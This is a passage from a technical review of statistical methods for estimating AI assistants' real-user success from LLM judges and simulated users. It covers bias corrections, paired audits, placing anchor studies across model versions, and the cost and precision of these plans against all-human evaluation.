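With λ = 1, the formula gives the new simulated rate minus the old gap. With λ = 1/J₀, it gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. The λ = 1 version adds the simulated improvement to a known starting point, so its error equals that of the uncorrected comparison. The average error of 3.8 points that Li found without a correction is therefore also the average error from transferring a constant gap. Li's results are strong evidence against transferring error rates, but much weaker evidence against subtracting a gap.

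An error of 3.8 points is still large here, since half of the real differences between versions were smaller than five points. The judges also tended to overstate the change from old to new, by 2.8 points on average, so the gap between their scores and the test results grew by that much per release. In one case, a new version of the agent program and a higher effort setting left Claude Sonnet 4.5's test results almost unchanged (−0.4 points), but two judges reported improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

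Random error caused part of the damage from the transferred error rates. The correction divides by Youden's index, and the judges' median index was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied random errors by roughly three to five. When Li simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the version, the correction still increased their average error by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, compared with an actual increase by a factor of 5.2. Li also resampled the tasks to measure the uncertainty, and 24.6% of the samples contained at least one old version with an index of zero or less, for which the correction is meaningless.

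How badly the transferred correction failed depended on the judge. For a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. That judge stopped responding partway through the experiment, so this result covers only the tasks it finished.

### Other agents, and checking both versions

Li repeated the test on AgentRewardBench, where human experts had labelled the work of four web-browsing agents as successful or not. Transferring error rates from one agent to another raised the comparison error from 4.3 to 6.7 points, averaged over 15 automatic evaluators, nearly all of them language models.

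The results were worse on τ-bench, where four judges read customer-service conversations between simulated customers and either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The transferred corrections were wrong by 28 points on average for airline tasks and 46 for retail, about four times the uncorrected error in each case. The test used the benchmark's automatic check as the reference and measured only the judges' errors, not the simulated customers'.

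One judge, GPT-6 Sol, even reversed the order of the two assistants. On retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9 points less often than Claude by the automatic check, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points higher than Claude. The shop's policy forbids the assistant to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o broke it 0.5 times. The automatic check doesn't cover this rule, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. A correction measured on GPT-4o could not have removed this error from the judge's ratings of Claude, because GPT-4o broke the rule far less often.

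Li recommends a paired audit instead. The developer draws a random sample of tasks, measures the real outcome of both versions on each one, and uses the judge's verdicts on all tasks only to make the estimate more precise, through tuned PPI. In simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true difference between versions about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for intervals based on the judges alone.

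However, the judges saved little work. With 80 tasks, the average interval was 14.9 points wide without a judge and 14.2 with one. The untuned difference estimator widened it to 19.8. On AgentRewardBench, tuned PPI narrowed the interval by 13%. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the few tasks where their results differ help measure the improvement. For the coding agents, the judges raised the effective sample size by about 13% for a single success rate but only 8% for a difference between versions.

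Detecting small improvements therefore takes many real outcomes. Li gives an example with 300 tasks, in which two versions differ by 5 points overall and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer must check both versions on 217 tasks without a judge, or 202 with a judge as informative as those on AgentRewardBench. If the developer wants to know about future tasks and not just these 300, the numbers rise to 778 and 613.

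### A confident estimate with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested judges on answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, with the answer key as the reference. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
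| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Tuned PPI with separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Using one set of error rates for both models made the weaker model look far better, with intervals that excluded the true value by a wide margin. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 (Youden's indices of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen (0.38 and 0.53). Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left the intervals too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

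Fiedler suggests reporting Youden's index for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a shared correction. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the differences in Youden's index were small enough to be chance. The two models were almost equally accurate in maths, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The check also requires correct labels for the new model, which a transferred correction is meant to avoid needing.

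### Customer-service agents with simulated users

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) comes closest to the support company's situation. It tested 25 configurations of 14 language models as customer-service agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Simulated users talked to the agents, a judge scored the conversations, and the benchmark's own check served as the reference for those scores. No real customers took part, but three people rated a sample of 150 conversations.

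Across all agents, the judge's ranking closely matched the benchmark's (rank correlation 0.94). The judge was much less reliable for agents of similar ability. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for larger differences. Averaging four judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

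Bodhwani and colleagues used human ratings to estimate a correction for each of six simulated-user personalities, such as cooperative, impatient or anxious. On the data used to fit it, the correction raised their measure of validity, a rank correlation, from 0.71 to 0.80. When they left each personality out of the fitting in turn and applied the correction to it, the correlation fell to 0.68, slightly worse than with no correction. The correction therefore failed to transfer across types of user, which is a different test from transfer across capability levels.

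The human ratings are another example of why approval is a risky target. Of the conversations the three raters found satisfactory, 57.5% failed the customer's task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample.

When the researchers replaced the simulated user's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.4, the ranking of the 25 agents hardly changed. But in a separate set of 12 configurations, some of them deliberately impaired, the average success rate fell from 32% to 21%. A gap between simulated and real users measured with one simulator would therefore have been wrong by about 11 points for the other.

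*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. Its method, CUE, turns records of real conversations into instructions for a simulated user, and aims to match how often and in what ways an assistant fails with real people. Simulated users fitted mostly to customer support also worked for document writing, maths tutoring and casual conversation. The improvement in the simulator therefore transferred to new tasks, but this doesn't establish whether the remaining gap between simulated and real users stays constant as assistants improve.

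### What separates the cases

The survey correction worked because much of the error came from the question being asked. The models misjudged an answer's popularity in much the same way in every country, so measuring the error in some countries helped correct the results in others. In Li's study, however, a large part of the error depended on the agent being judged. A stronger agent wrote more convincing failures, and one judge penalised a habit of Claude's.

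A simulated user's error probably comes partly from its own behavior and partly from how the assistant responds to it. A simulated customer may give every assistant all its details at once, but how much this helps depends on the assistant. To help separate the two sources, the company can compare the gap between simulated and real-user results for each type of task at two anchor levels. If the same types of task have about the same gap at both levels, more of the error is likely to carry over to the next version. If the gap appears on different tasks at each level, a transferred correction is riskier.

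Distance from the anchors also affects whether a correction transfers. Zerhoudi's test countries and Upworthy's later headlines resembled the cases used to estimate the corrections. But closeness was not enough for Li's judges, whose corrections failed between successive releases. The real difference between neighbouring versions is small, so even a modest change in the error can hide or reverse it.

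The quality of the proxy matters most when the correction divides by Youden's index. For simulated users, transferring the gap between real and simulated success rates is safer than transferring the error rates. In the earlier example of a perfect simulator, the gap is zero, but chance differences between real and simulated conversations reduce Youden's index to 0.19. If a new version raises both success rates from 70% to 75%, subtracting the old gap gives the correct 75%, while transferring the old error rates gives 70 + 5/0.19, or about 96%.

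## Choosing the anchor levels and dividing the sample

The support company studied people at levels 0 and 4, with 200 conversations at each. Whether that was a good choice depends on which levels it wants to know about and how it expects the gap to change. If the gap were constant, one anchor level would be enough, and it could be any version. If the gap follows a straight line, the company needs two anchors, and their positions and sample sizes determine how precise the estimates are at the other levels.

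### How precise a transferred estimate is

With a linear gap, the estimated gap at level c is a weighted sum of the two measured gaps. For anchors at levels 0 and 4, the weights are

w₀ = (4 − c)/4 and w₄ = c/4

and the estimated real success rate is

estimated H(c) = S(c) − w₀b(0) − w₄b(4)

At level 2 both weights are 0.5. At level 5 they are −0.25 and 1.25, because level 5 is past level 4 by a quarter of the distance between the anchors.

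Suppose the company has run so many simulated conversations that their chance error is negligible, and that it ignores the extra precision it could gain from shared tasks. Each measured gap is then exactly as uncertain as the real success rate in it. If the company recruits different people and draws fresh tasks at each level, the two errors are independent, and

variance of the estimate = w₀²σ₀²/n₀ + w₄²σ₄²/n₄

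Here σ is the standard deviation of individual real results at an anchor level, and n is the number of real conversations there. At a success rate of 46%, σ is 49.8 points, and at 70% it is 45.8 points. With 200 conversations at each level, the measured gaps have standard errors of 3.5 and 3.2 points.

At level 2 the estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points, smaller than that of either measured gap, because averaging two independent errors partly cancels them. At level 5 the standard error is 4.1 points, so the estimate of 74% has a 95% margin of about eight points either way. That margin covers only chance error, not the additional error that arises if the gap doesn't follow a straight line.

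### Dividing the conversations

An error of 4 points in the gap at level 0 moves the estimate at level 5 by 1 point. The same error at level 4 moves it by 5 points, so the company should hold more of its real conversations at level 4. The estimate's variance is smallest when the number of conversations at each anchor is proportional to the absolute value of the anchor's weight times its standard deviation. Broniatowski and Celant (2014), in *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs*, derive this rule for equal standard deviations.

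For level 5, the products are 0.25 × 49.8 = 12.5 and 1.25 × 45.8 = 57.3. The company should then hold about 71 of its 400 conversations at level 0 and 329 at level 4, which lowers the standard error from 4.1 to 3.5 points. If the gap is linear in log-odds, the best division is almost the same, at 62 and 338.

The table compares this division with three others, assuming a linear gap and real success rates of 58% at level 2 and 64% at level 3.

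| Real conversations | Standard error at level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at level 0, 200 at level 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 71 at level 0, 329 at level 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 133 each at levels 0, 2 and 4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 200 at level 3, 200 at level 4 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 11.9 |

The best division depends on what the company wants to estimate. The division that suits level 5 makes the estimate at level 2 a third less precise. If the company mainly wants to know how fast the gap grows, it should split the conversations almost evenly, because the two weights are equal in size.

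The formula can also give a false sense of precision. Under the linear model, the estimated improvement from version 4 to version 5 is 4 points, which is the simulated improvement of 6 points minus 2 points of growth in the gap. With the even split, this estimate has a standard error of only 1.2 points, while a direct comparison with 200 real conversations on each version would have a standard error of about 4.5. Nearly all of the apparent advantage comes from assuming that the gap grows by the same amount at every step. In Li's tests of coding agents, the gap between judges' scores and test results changed by an average of 3.8 points between successive versions, about three times the 1.2-point standard error.

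Broniatowski and Celant point out that when the aim is to estimate a single level and that level can be measured, all the measurements should go there. If people can already use version 5, about 158 real conversations with it would give the same 3.5-point standard error as 400 at the anchors, without any gap model. Anchors at other levels make sense when the company can't yet test the target with people, or when it wants estimates for several levels from one set of studies.

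The same principle applies to dividing conversations between types of task at one anchor level. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated how best to divide human ratings that supplement a judge's. In one example, a judge has rated 1,000 items in two equal groups, and its ratings account for 80% of the variance in human ratings in one group and 30% in the other. The fewest human ratings that can match the precision of 200 human ratings alone are 94, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. Across Kim's cases, the saving reached 12.9% when the judge was much better in one group, but was barely 2% when the groups differed less. For a company with a few hundred conversations, dividing them well between task types matters less than dividing them well between anchor levels.

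### Optimal designs and their weakness

Hoel and Levine worked out the best anchor positions for extrapolation in 1964, for any gap model that is a polynomial, such as a straight line or a parabola. Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019), in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, summarize the result. It uses a scale on which the lowest level open to study is −1 and the highest is 1. For a polynomial of degree k, the best anchors are at

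cos(jπ/k), for j = 0, 1, …, k

For a straight line (k = 1), the anchor levels are the two ends. A parabola adds the midpoint, giving levels 0, 2 and 4 in the example. A cubic needs levels 0, 1, 3 and 4.

If all real results have the same standard deviation σ and the company divides N conversations in proportion to the weights, the standard error at the target is

(σ/√N) × T(z)

where z is the target's position on the new scale and T is a Chebyshev polynomial. For a line T(z) = z, for a parabola it is 2z² − 1, and for a cubic it is 4z³ − 3z. Level 5 is at z = 1.5 and level 6 at z = 2.

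| Gap model | T at level 5 | T at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.5 | 2 |
| Parabola | 3.5 | 7 |
| Cubic | 9 | 26 |

With 400 conversations and a standard deviation of 48 points, σ/√N is 2.4 points. The standard error at level 5 is therefore about 3.6 points if the gap is modeled as a straight line, 8.4 if it is modeled as a parabola, and almost 22 if it is modeled as a cubic. A few hundred conversations are enough to extrapolate a straight line, but hardly enough for anything more flexible.

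Under the same formula, wide spacing is efficient because two anchors close together give a poor estimate of the slope, and extrapolation magnifies the error. With anchors at levels 3 and 4, the weights for level 5 are −1 and 2, and the standard error is 7.3 points. With anchors at levels 0 and 4, it is 4.1 points, even though level 0 is farther from the target than level 3. *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1965) extended the result to some non-polynomial curves.

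All of this depends on choosing the right kind of curve. Broniatowski and Celant call knowing the polynomial's degree "an important and strong assumption". The optimal design has exactly as many anchors as the curve has unknown coefficients, so the fitted curve always passes through every measured gap. For example, a straight line fits any two points, so with two anchors the company would not notice if the gap peaked between them.

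*Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) shows how much spreading out the anchors can reduce worst-case bias, and how much it increases variance. In one example, which fits a straight line over 40 equally spaced levels, putting half the sample at each end gives the most precise predictions on average across the range. According to the paper's formulas, spreading the sample evenly over all 40 levels raises the average variance by about 48%, but if the true relationship is curved, it cuts the worst-case squared bias to a twentieth of its value with the two-end design. With only the five levels from 0 to 4, an even spread raises the variance by a third and cuts the worst-case squared bias to 40% of its two-end value. The paper also shows how to find designs between these extremes that minimize the variance for a given limit on the bias. The variance and bias figures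 concern predictions inside the studied range, so they support extra anchors for interpolation more directly than for extrapolation.

Planning for a flexible curve may lose little efficiency if the true curve turns out to be simple. In *Model-robust Bayesian design through Generalised Additive Models for monitoring submerged shoals* (2022), a marine surveying study, designs based on a flexible curve kept more than 90% of the efficiency of the best designs for a line, a parabola and a cubic. Designs based on too simple a curve could lose much more efficiency.

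### Reasons to add or move an anchor

When the company wants to interpolate, it can add a middle level with little loss of precision. If a third of the conversations are moved to level 2, the standard error there stays at 2.4 points and the standard error at level 3 rises only from 2.6 to 2.7. The company can then check whether the middle gap lies near the line, although a sample of this size would reliably detect only a large bend.

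Adding a middle level increases the standard error more when extrapolating. At level 5, the standard error is 3.5 points for the best design without a middle level and 4.9 points for an even three-way split. A better compromise is 70 conversations at level 0, 80 at level 2 and 250 at level 4, which gives 3.9 points.

Using only the level next to the target may even be better. If the company ran all 400 conversations at level 4 and subtracted the gap it found there, the standard error at level 5 would be 2.3 points. The estimate would also be off by however much the gap changes between the two levels. If that change is less than about 2.6 points, the typical total error is smaller than with the fitted line. The company's existing data are too imprecise to show whether the change is that small. The gap's measured growth of 8 points over four levels has a standard error of 4.8, so growth per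 level could plausibly be anywhere from zero to more than 4 points.

Changes in the assistant's behaviour are another reason to add anchors. If version 3 was the first to ask customers to confirm each step, the gap may jump between versions 2 and 3. A straight line from level 0 to level 4 would then spread the jump over the whole range and misestimate the gap on both sides of it. Anchors at levels 2 and 3 would measure the jump directly.

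The simulated results can also suggest anchor levels, since the company has them for every version. In the example, simulated success rises by 8 points per level up to level 4 and then by only 6. Because S(c) = H(c) + b(c), a bend in the simulated curve means that the slope of the real success rate, the gap or both has changed. Measuring real users near the bend can show which. A straight simulated curve is weaker evidence that neither slope has changed, because a slowdown in real progress and a faster-growing gap could cancel out.

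### Strong reference models in a study of saturated benchmarks

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested how the choice of anchors affects estimates for newer models. The study examined whether benchmark questions easy enough for all strong models to answer correctly can still reveal how capable a new model is. A judge read records of finished work, compared pairs of correct solutions, and picked the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. The study used no simulated users or human ratings.

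The researchers used seven or eight reference models from the previous half-year as anchors. They knew these models' abilities on harder questions, so they could work out how the judge's preferences related to ability and place each new model on the same scale. Across 16 new models, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for giving every new model the average ability of the references.

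The researchers then found that removing the strongest references hurt the results substantially more than removing the weakest. They take this to suggest that strong references are important anchors, particularly for new models that exceed most of the reference set. But with the full set, the error did not grow as new models moved further above the strongest reference, so an anchor may not need to be as capable as the target.

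A change in the kind of model caused far larger errors. When the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, judges using older references underestimated the mathematical ability of all five that were tested, by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three non-reasoning models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the error, though that difference could be due to chance.

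Older references also made predictions worse. For science questions, the error in predicting early-2026 models rose from 0.25 with references from late 2025 to 10.39 with references from 2023. Predictions got worse in the same way for models older than the references, so the cause was probably distance from the references in general and not just the newer models' greater ability. Having the judge assess more questions didn't reliably help either. In at least two cases the estimates got worse, possibly because the judge's errors were all in the same direction.

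For the support company, these results favour putting most real conversations on the strongest version available, as the division for level 5 already does. They also count against using a very old version as the lower anchor just to widen the spacing between anchors. If level 0 was a simple scripted assistant and the later versions, including the target, plan and use tools, the weakest version that also plans and uses tools is the better lower anchor.

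### Choosing levels one at a time

A company that runs its studies one after another can use the early results to choose the next level. One rule is to pick the level that would most reduce the predicted uncertainty at the target. Suppose the target is level 5, and the company has 200 real conversations at each of levels 0 and 4 and can afford another 100. Adding them at level 4 would lower the standard error at the target from 4.1 to 3.4 points. Adding them at level 2 would lower it to 4.0, and adding them at level 0 would barely change it. With a linear gap, this calculation uses only the positions of the levels, the sample sizes and the standard deviations, so the company can do it before the first study. Running the studies in sequence helps only if the early results can change the gap model.

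*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how well a large language model will perform from smaller, cheaper training runs. (The coding-agent study is by a different researcher.) Choosing training runs is similar to choosing anchor levels, except that the runs measure models instead of people. The test covered 65 formulas from eight kinds of task. Each rule chose runs until it had spent a fixed share of the total cost, 10% for most tasks and 50% for two of them. The table shows how well the fitted formulas then predicted the expensive runs, averaged over the eight tasks. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than predicting the average.

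| Runs used to fit the formula | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Chosen for uncertainty at the target, including disagreement between plausible fits | 0.79 |
| Chosen for uncertainty at the target, using the best fit only | 0.77 |
| Chosen for precise coefficients | 0.61 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | 0.29 |
| All available runs | 0.71 |

Choosing runs to predict the target well worked better than choosing them to estimate the coefficients precisely. It also worked better than using all the data, probably because none of the formulas was exactly right and the many small runs pulled the fit away from the region of interest. Closeness to the target was not enough by itself, since the more expensive half of the runs, which were closer to the target, gave an average R² of only 0.61, compared with 0.32 for the cheaper half.

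Li and colleagues warn that their method may fail if there is an abrupt change that neither the small runs nor the formula reflects. The method also starts with 2.5 runs for each unknown coefficient. A straight line has two coefficients, so it would need five anchor levels before the rule could be used to choose another. A company with only two or three anchors can use the principle but not the whole method.

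The gap models that fit both of the company's anchors give such similar estimates at levels 1 to 3 that no affordable study there could distinguish between them. Their estimates differ much more at level 6, so a study of that version, once it exists, would help to choose between them.

A cheaper rule is to run several simulators and study people at the level where the simulators disagree most. This can find errors that belong to one simulator. But suppose each result is the real rate plus a shared error plus an error of the simulator's own:

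S₁ = H + shared error + e₁ and S₂ = H + shared error + e₂

Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared error and leaves e₁ − e₂, so comparing the simulators can't reveal the error they share. Three simulators might give 73%, 74% and 75% at a level where people succeed 60% of the time, and a company following the rule would measure real users at other levels. Shared errors can be large, as Zerhoudi's survey test showed.

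Agreement between models may be more useful for choosing tasks within a level. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of human ratings to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow human ones. The method draws 20 random sets of items, and people rate the set on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with those models on all items. The average error was 18.7% lower than with a single random set. Unell, Boneh and colleagues say that the method relies on errors between models being a good guide to errors between models and people. Shared errors can break this assumption.

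When the company's decision depends on a threshold, it can instead study the level whose estimate is the fewest standard errors from that threshold. Suppose it will release the cheapest version that succeeds with at least 65% of real users. With the even split, the estimate for version 2 is 58%, almost three standard errors below the threshold. The estimate for version 3 is 64% with a standard error of 2.6 points, so version 3 has roughly a one-in-three chance of meeting the threshold if the gap model is right. Another 200 real conversations at level 3 would reduce the standard error there to about 2.1 points and make the estimate depend less on the gap model. The company should fix the number of extra conversations in advance, because if it kept adding them until the estimate passed 65%, it would approve too many versions that fall short.

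Unell and colleagues also used their method to decide whether a judge was reliable enough to deploy. It beat random selection in 65% of comparisons, which is some evidence for choosing human data carefully before a threshold decision. They did not test choosing the cases nearest the threshold.

The table gives reasonable starting points for each purpose. The numbers are for 400 real conversations in the support company's example.

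| Purpose | Anchor levels | Division of real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate versions between the weakest and strongest | Lowest, middle and highest | About 133 each |
| Estimate the next version when there is good reason to expect a linear gap | Weakest comparable version and strongest available | 71 and 329 |
| Estimate the next version when the shape of the gap is in doubt | Lowest, middle and strongest available | 70, 80 and 250 |
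| Estimate the next version from a single study | The version just before it | All 400 |
| Measure the effect of a new behaviour on the gap | Last version without it and first version with it | 200 each |
| Compare two neighbouring versions | Both versions, on the same tasks | 200 each |
| Decide whether a version passes a threshold | The version whose estimate is closest to the threshold, relative to its standard error | All further conversations, with the number fixed in advance |

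## Cost and accuracy against an all-human evaluation

Instead of correcting simulated results, the support company could study people at every capability level. This costs more but needs no gap model, so the company has to compare the price and accuracy of the two plans.

### The cost model

The total cost of an evaluation is

cost = G + K × F + p_H × real conversations + p_S × simulated conversations

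Here K is the number of studies with people, and F is the fixed cost of each study, which covers recruitment, instructions and testing the software. A real conversation costs p_H and a simulated one costs p_S. G is the one-off cost of building and checking the simulator, which an all-human evaluation avoids.

Suppose a real conversation costs $20 and a simulated one $0.20, with 200 real conversations per study and 1,000 simulated ones at each of the six levels. The last column adds an invented set-up cost of $3,000 per study.

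| Plan | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Cost of conversations | Cost with set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at all six levels | 1,200 | 0 | $24,000 | $42,000 |
| Two anchors | 400 | 6,000 | $9,200 | $15,200 |
| Three anchors | 600 | 6,000 | $13,200 | $22,200 |

With two anchors the company saves $26,800, as long as the simulator itself costs less than that to build and check.

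A price ratio of 100 to 1 is realistic. Dou and colleagues paid more than 50 times as much for a real conversation as for a simulated one. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) ran a simulated survey experiment on inflation expectations at a thousandth of the cost of the human version. At such ratios, the total cost depends far more on the number of human studies than on the price of simulation. Halving the simulation price would save the company $600, while dropping one human study would save $7,000.

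Set-up costs may also recur in full with each new version. *EuroExec* (2026), an evaluation of language models on executive decisions, relied on human experts. It warns that adding newer models without repeating the whole study becomes less feasible as the organisation loses access to those experts.

### Comparing accuracy

A direct study of a version has chance error but no bias, provided that its tasks and participants are representative. A transferred correction adds a bias if the gap model is wrong. The mean squared error counts both:

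mean squared error = variance + bias²

At level 2, a direct study with 200 people has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the estimate interpolated from two anchors has one of 2.4. The interpolated estimate therefore has the lower mean squared error only if the gap model is wrong by less than

√(3.5² − 2.4²) ≈ 2.5 points

This is the break-even bias, and it leaves little room for error. If the true gap at level 2 is between the measured gaps of 4 and 12 points, the linear estimate of 8 could be off by up to 4 points.

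At level 5, a direct study is more accurate even if the gap is perfectly linear. Its standard error is 3.1 points with 200 conversations, compared with 3.5 points for the best split of 400 conversations between the two anchors.

The next table shows the typical total error (the square root of the mean squared error) with 200 real conversations at each anchor, and how many real conversations at the target level would be needed for the same accuracy.

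| Error in the gap model | Level 2: total error | Level 2: equivalent conversations | Level 5: total error | Level 5: equivalent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.4 | 425 | 4.1 | 112 |
| 2 points | 3.1 | 250 | 4.6 | 91 |
| 4 points | 4.7 | 112 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 8 points | 8.4 | 35 | 9.0 | 24 |

With the same $9,200 budget as the two-anchor plan, and ignoring set-up costs, an all-human evaluation could include about 77 real conversations at each of the six levels. Its standard error would be 5.6 points at level 2 and 5.0 at level 5, and the break-even bias would rise to about 5 points at level 2 and almost 3 at level 5. If each study cost $3,000 to set up, set-up alone would cost $18,000 for the six levels, more than the whole two-anchor plan.

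The company can also interpolate without a simulator, by drawing a straight line between the real results at levels 0 and 4. This gives 58% at level 2, the same as the corrected simulation, with the same standard error. The two methods agree at levels 1 and 3 as well, because simulated success rises by 8 points per level from 0 to 4. The simulation would add information if, for example, it showed a jump in success between levels 2 and 3 that also occurred with real users. Extended to level 5, the line gives 76%, while the corrected simulation gives 74% because simulated progress slows after level 4.

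*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes measuring a language model by its "equivalent sample size", the smallest amount of human data from which a conventional model could learn to predict people as well as the language model does. If a simple formula had to be fitted to at least 50 real conversations to predict new ones as well as the simulator, the simulator's equivalent sample size would be 50 conversations.

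A lower mean squared error does not guarantee a better ranking or a reliable margin of error. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports this for automatic scores of 19 question-answering systems. One method used early human labels to decide where to collect more. It lowered the mean squared error for 17 of the systems, but the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. A company that wants to rank its versions should therefore check how often each plan would rank them correctly.

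### What a simulator saves at a single level

Most of the saving in the cost table comes from skipping levels, which depends on the gap model. Without a gap model, PPI can still reduce the number of real conversations within one level, but it saves much less.

Kim treats this as a two-stage design, in which a judge rates all N items and people rate a random subset. Suppose the developer wants the precision of n* human ratings, and the judge's ratings explain a share R² of the variance in human ones. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of human ratings needed:

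n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N)

To match the precision of 200 human ratings when R² is 0.7, a developer needs 65 human ratings if the judge rates 2,000 items. If 100 human ratings are available, 400 judge ratings are enough. The number of human ratings can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many items the judge rates. These are calculations, not experimental results, and they require a pilot study to estimate R².

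An R² of 0.7 is far above anything reported for single conversations with simulated users. The table applies the formula to the support company at more realistic values of R². It shows the cost of matching the accuracy of 200 real conversations, priced at $4,000, when simulated users attempt 1,000 tasks.

| Correlation between real and simulated results | R² | Real conversations needed | Total cost | Saving |
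|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.085 | 187 | $3,940 | 1.5% |
| 0.36 | 0.13 | 179 | $3,780 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 158 | $3,360 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 114 | $2,480 | 38% |

Dou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for single tutoring conversations, which corresponds to a saving of about 5%. The two-anchor plan cuts the cost of conversations by 62%, but it has to assume that the gap model is right.

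*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses the same relation between R² and sample size to plan comparisons between two groups. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 75%, with different people testing each version. Without a simulator, it needs about 1,250 real conversations per version. With a correlation of 0.5 and plentiful simulated conversations, it needs about 940.

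If both versions attempt the same tasks, the relevant correlation is between the human and simulated differences in score. For automatic scores of machine translations, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derived in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human ratings saved is approximately the square of this correlation. A simulator could predict well which tasks are hard and still save almost no human ratings, because it might not predict which tasks the new version handles better. In Li's test with coding agents, judges narrowed the interval for such a difference by only 5% at 80 tasks.

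### Why a judge can at most halve the human labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a yes-or-no judge agrees with the true result no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, no unbiased correction based on a random sample of labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge misgrades 10 of the 100 answers. Even if the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, it also rejects 10 correct ones. Half of its 20 rejections are then wrong, so they are a poor guide to where the model fails. The squared correlation between verdicts and true results is 0.44, which increases the effective sample size by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.44), or 1.8. Dorner and colleagues show that under their condition the squared correlation never exceeds 0.5, so the factor is at most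 2.

They then calculated the best possible factor on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench (expert comparisons of chatbot answers). With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below 2. The factor improved somewhat when Llama 3.1 405B, acting as judge, gave probabilities instead of verdicts. It then slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B as well, but stayed below 2 for stronger models.

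The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. More careful sampling can also help a little.

The proof covers any yes-or-no substitute for the true result, so it also applies to simulated users. It requires that real and simulated results agree on at least half the tasks, and that this agreement rate is no higher than people's success rate. The perfect simulator described earlier meets this condition, because its results agree with people's on 66% of tasks and people succeed on 70%. At level 4 of the support example, the results agree on 80% of the shared tasks, which is too high for the proof to set a limit, but the actual factor is still only about 1.3.

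A transferred correction can exceed the limit because it is not guaranteed to be unbiased. At level 2, where the company held no conversations with real users, the interpolated estimate seems as accurate as one based on 425 of them. That figure assumes that the gap between simulated and real results changes linearly with capability level. If the gap were curved, no improvement in the simulator would make the figure reliable.

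### Measured savings with human ratings

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested how much judges help when the true measurements are ratings by people with experience in the job. Workers had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 of these ratings.

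Workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the judges accepted from 3.0% to 97.9%. Calibrating the judges on human ratings removed nearly all of the average error. But a constant fitted to the human ratings, with no judge, estimated the overall acceptance rate about as well.

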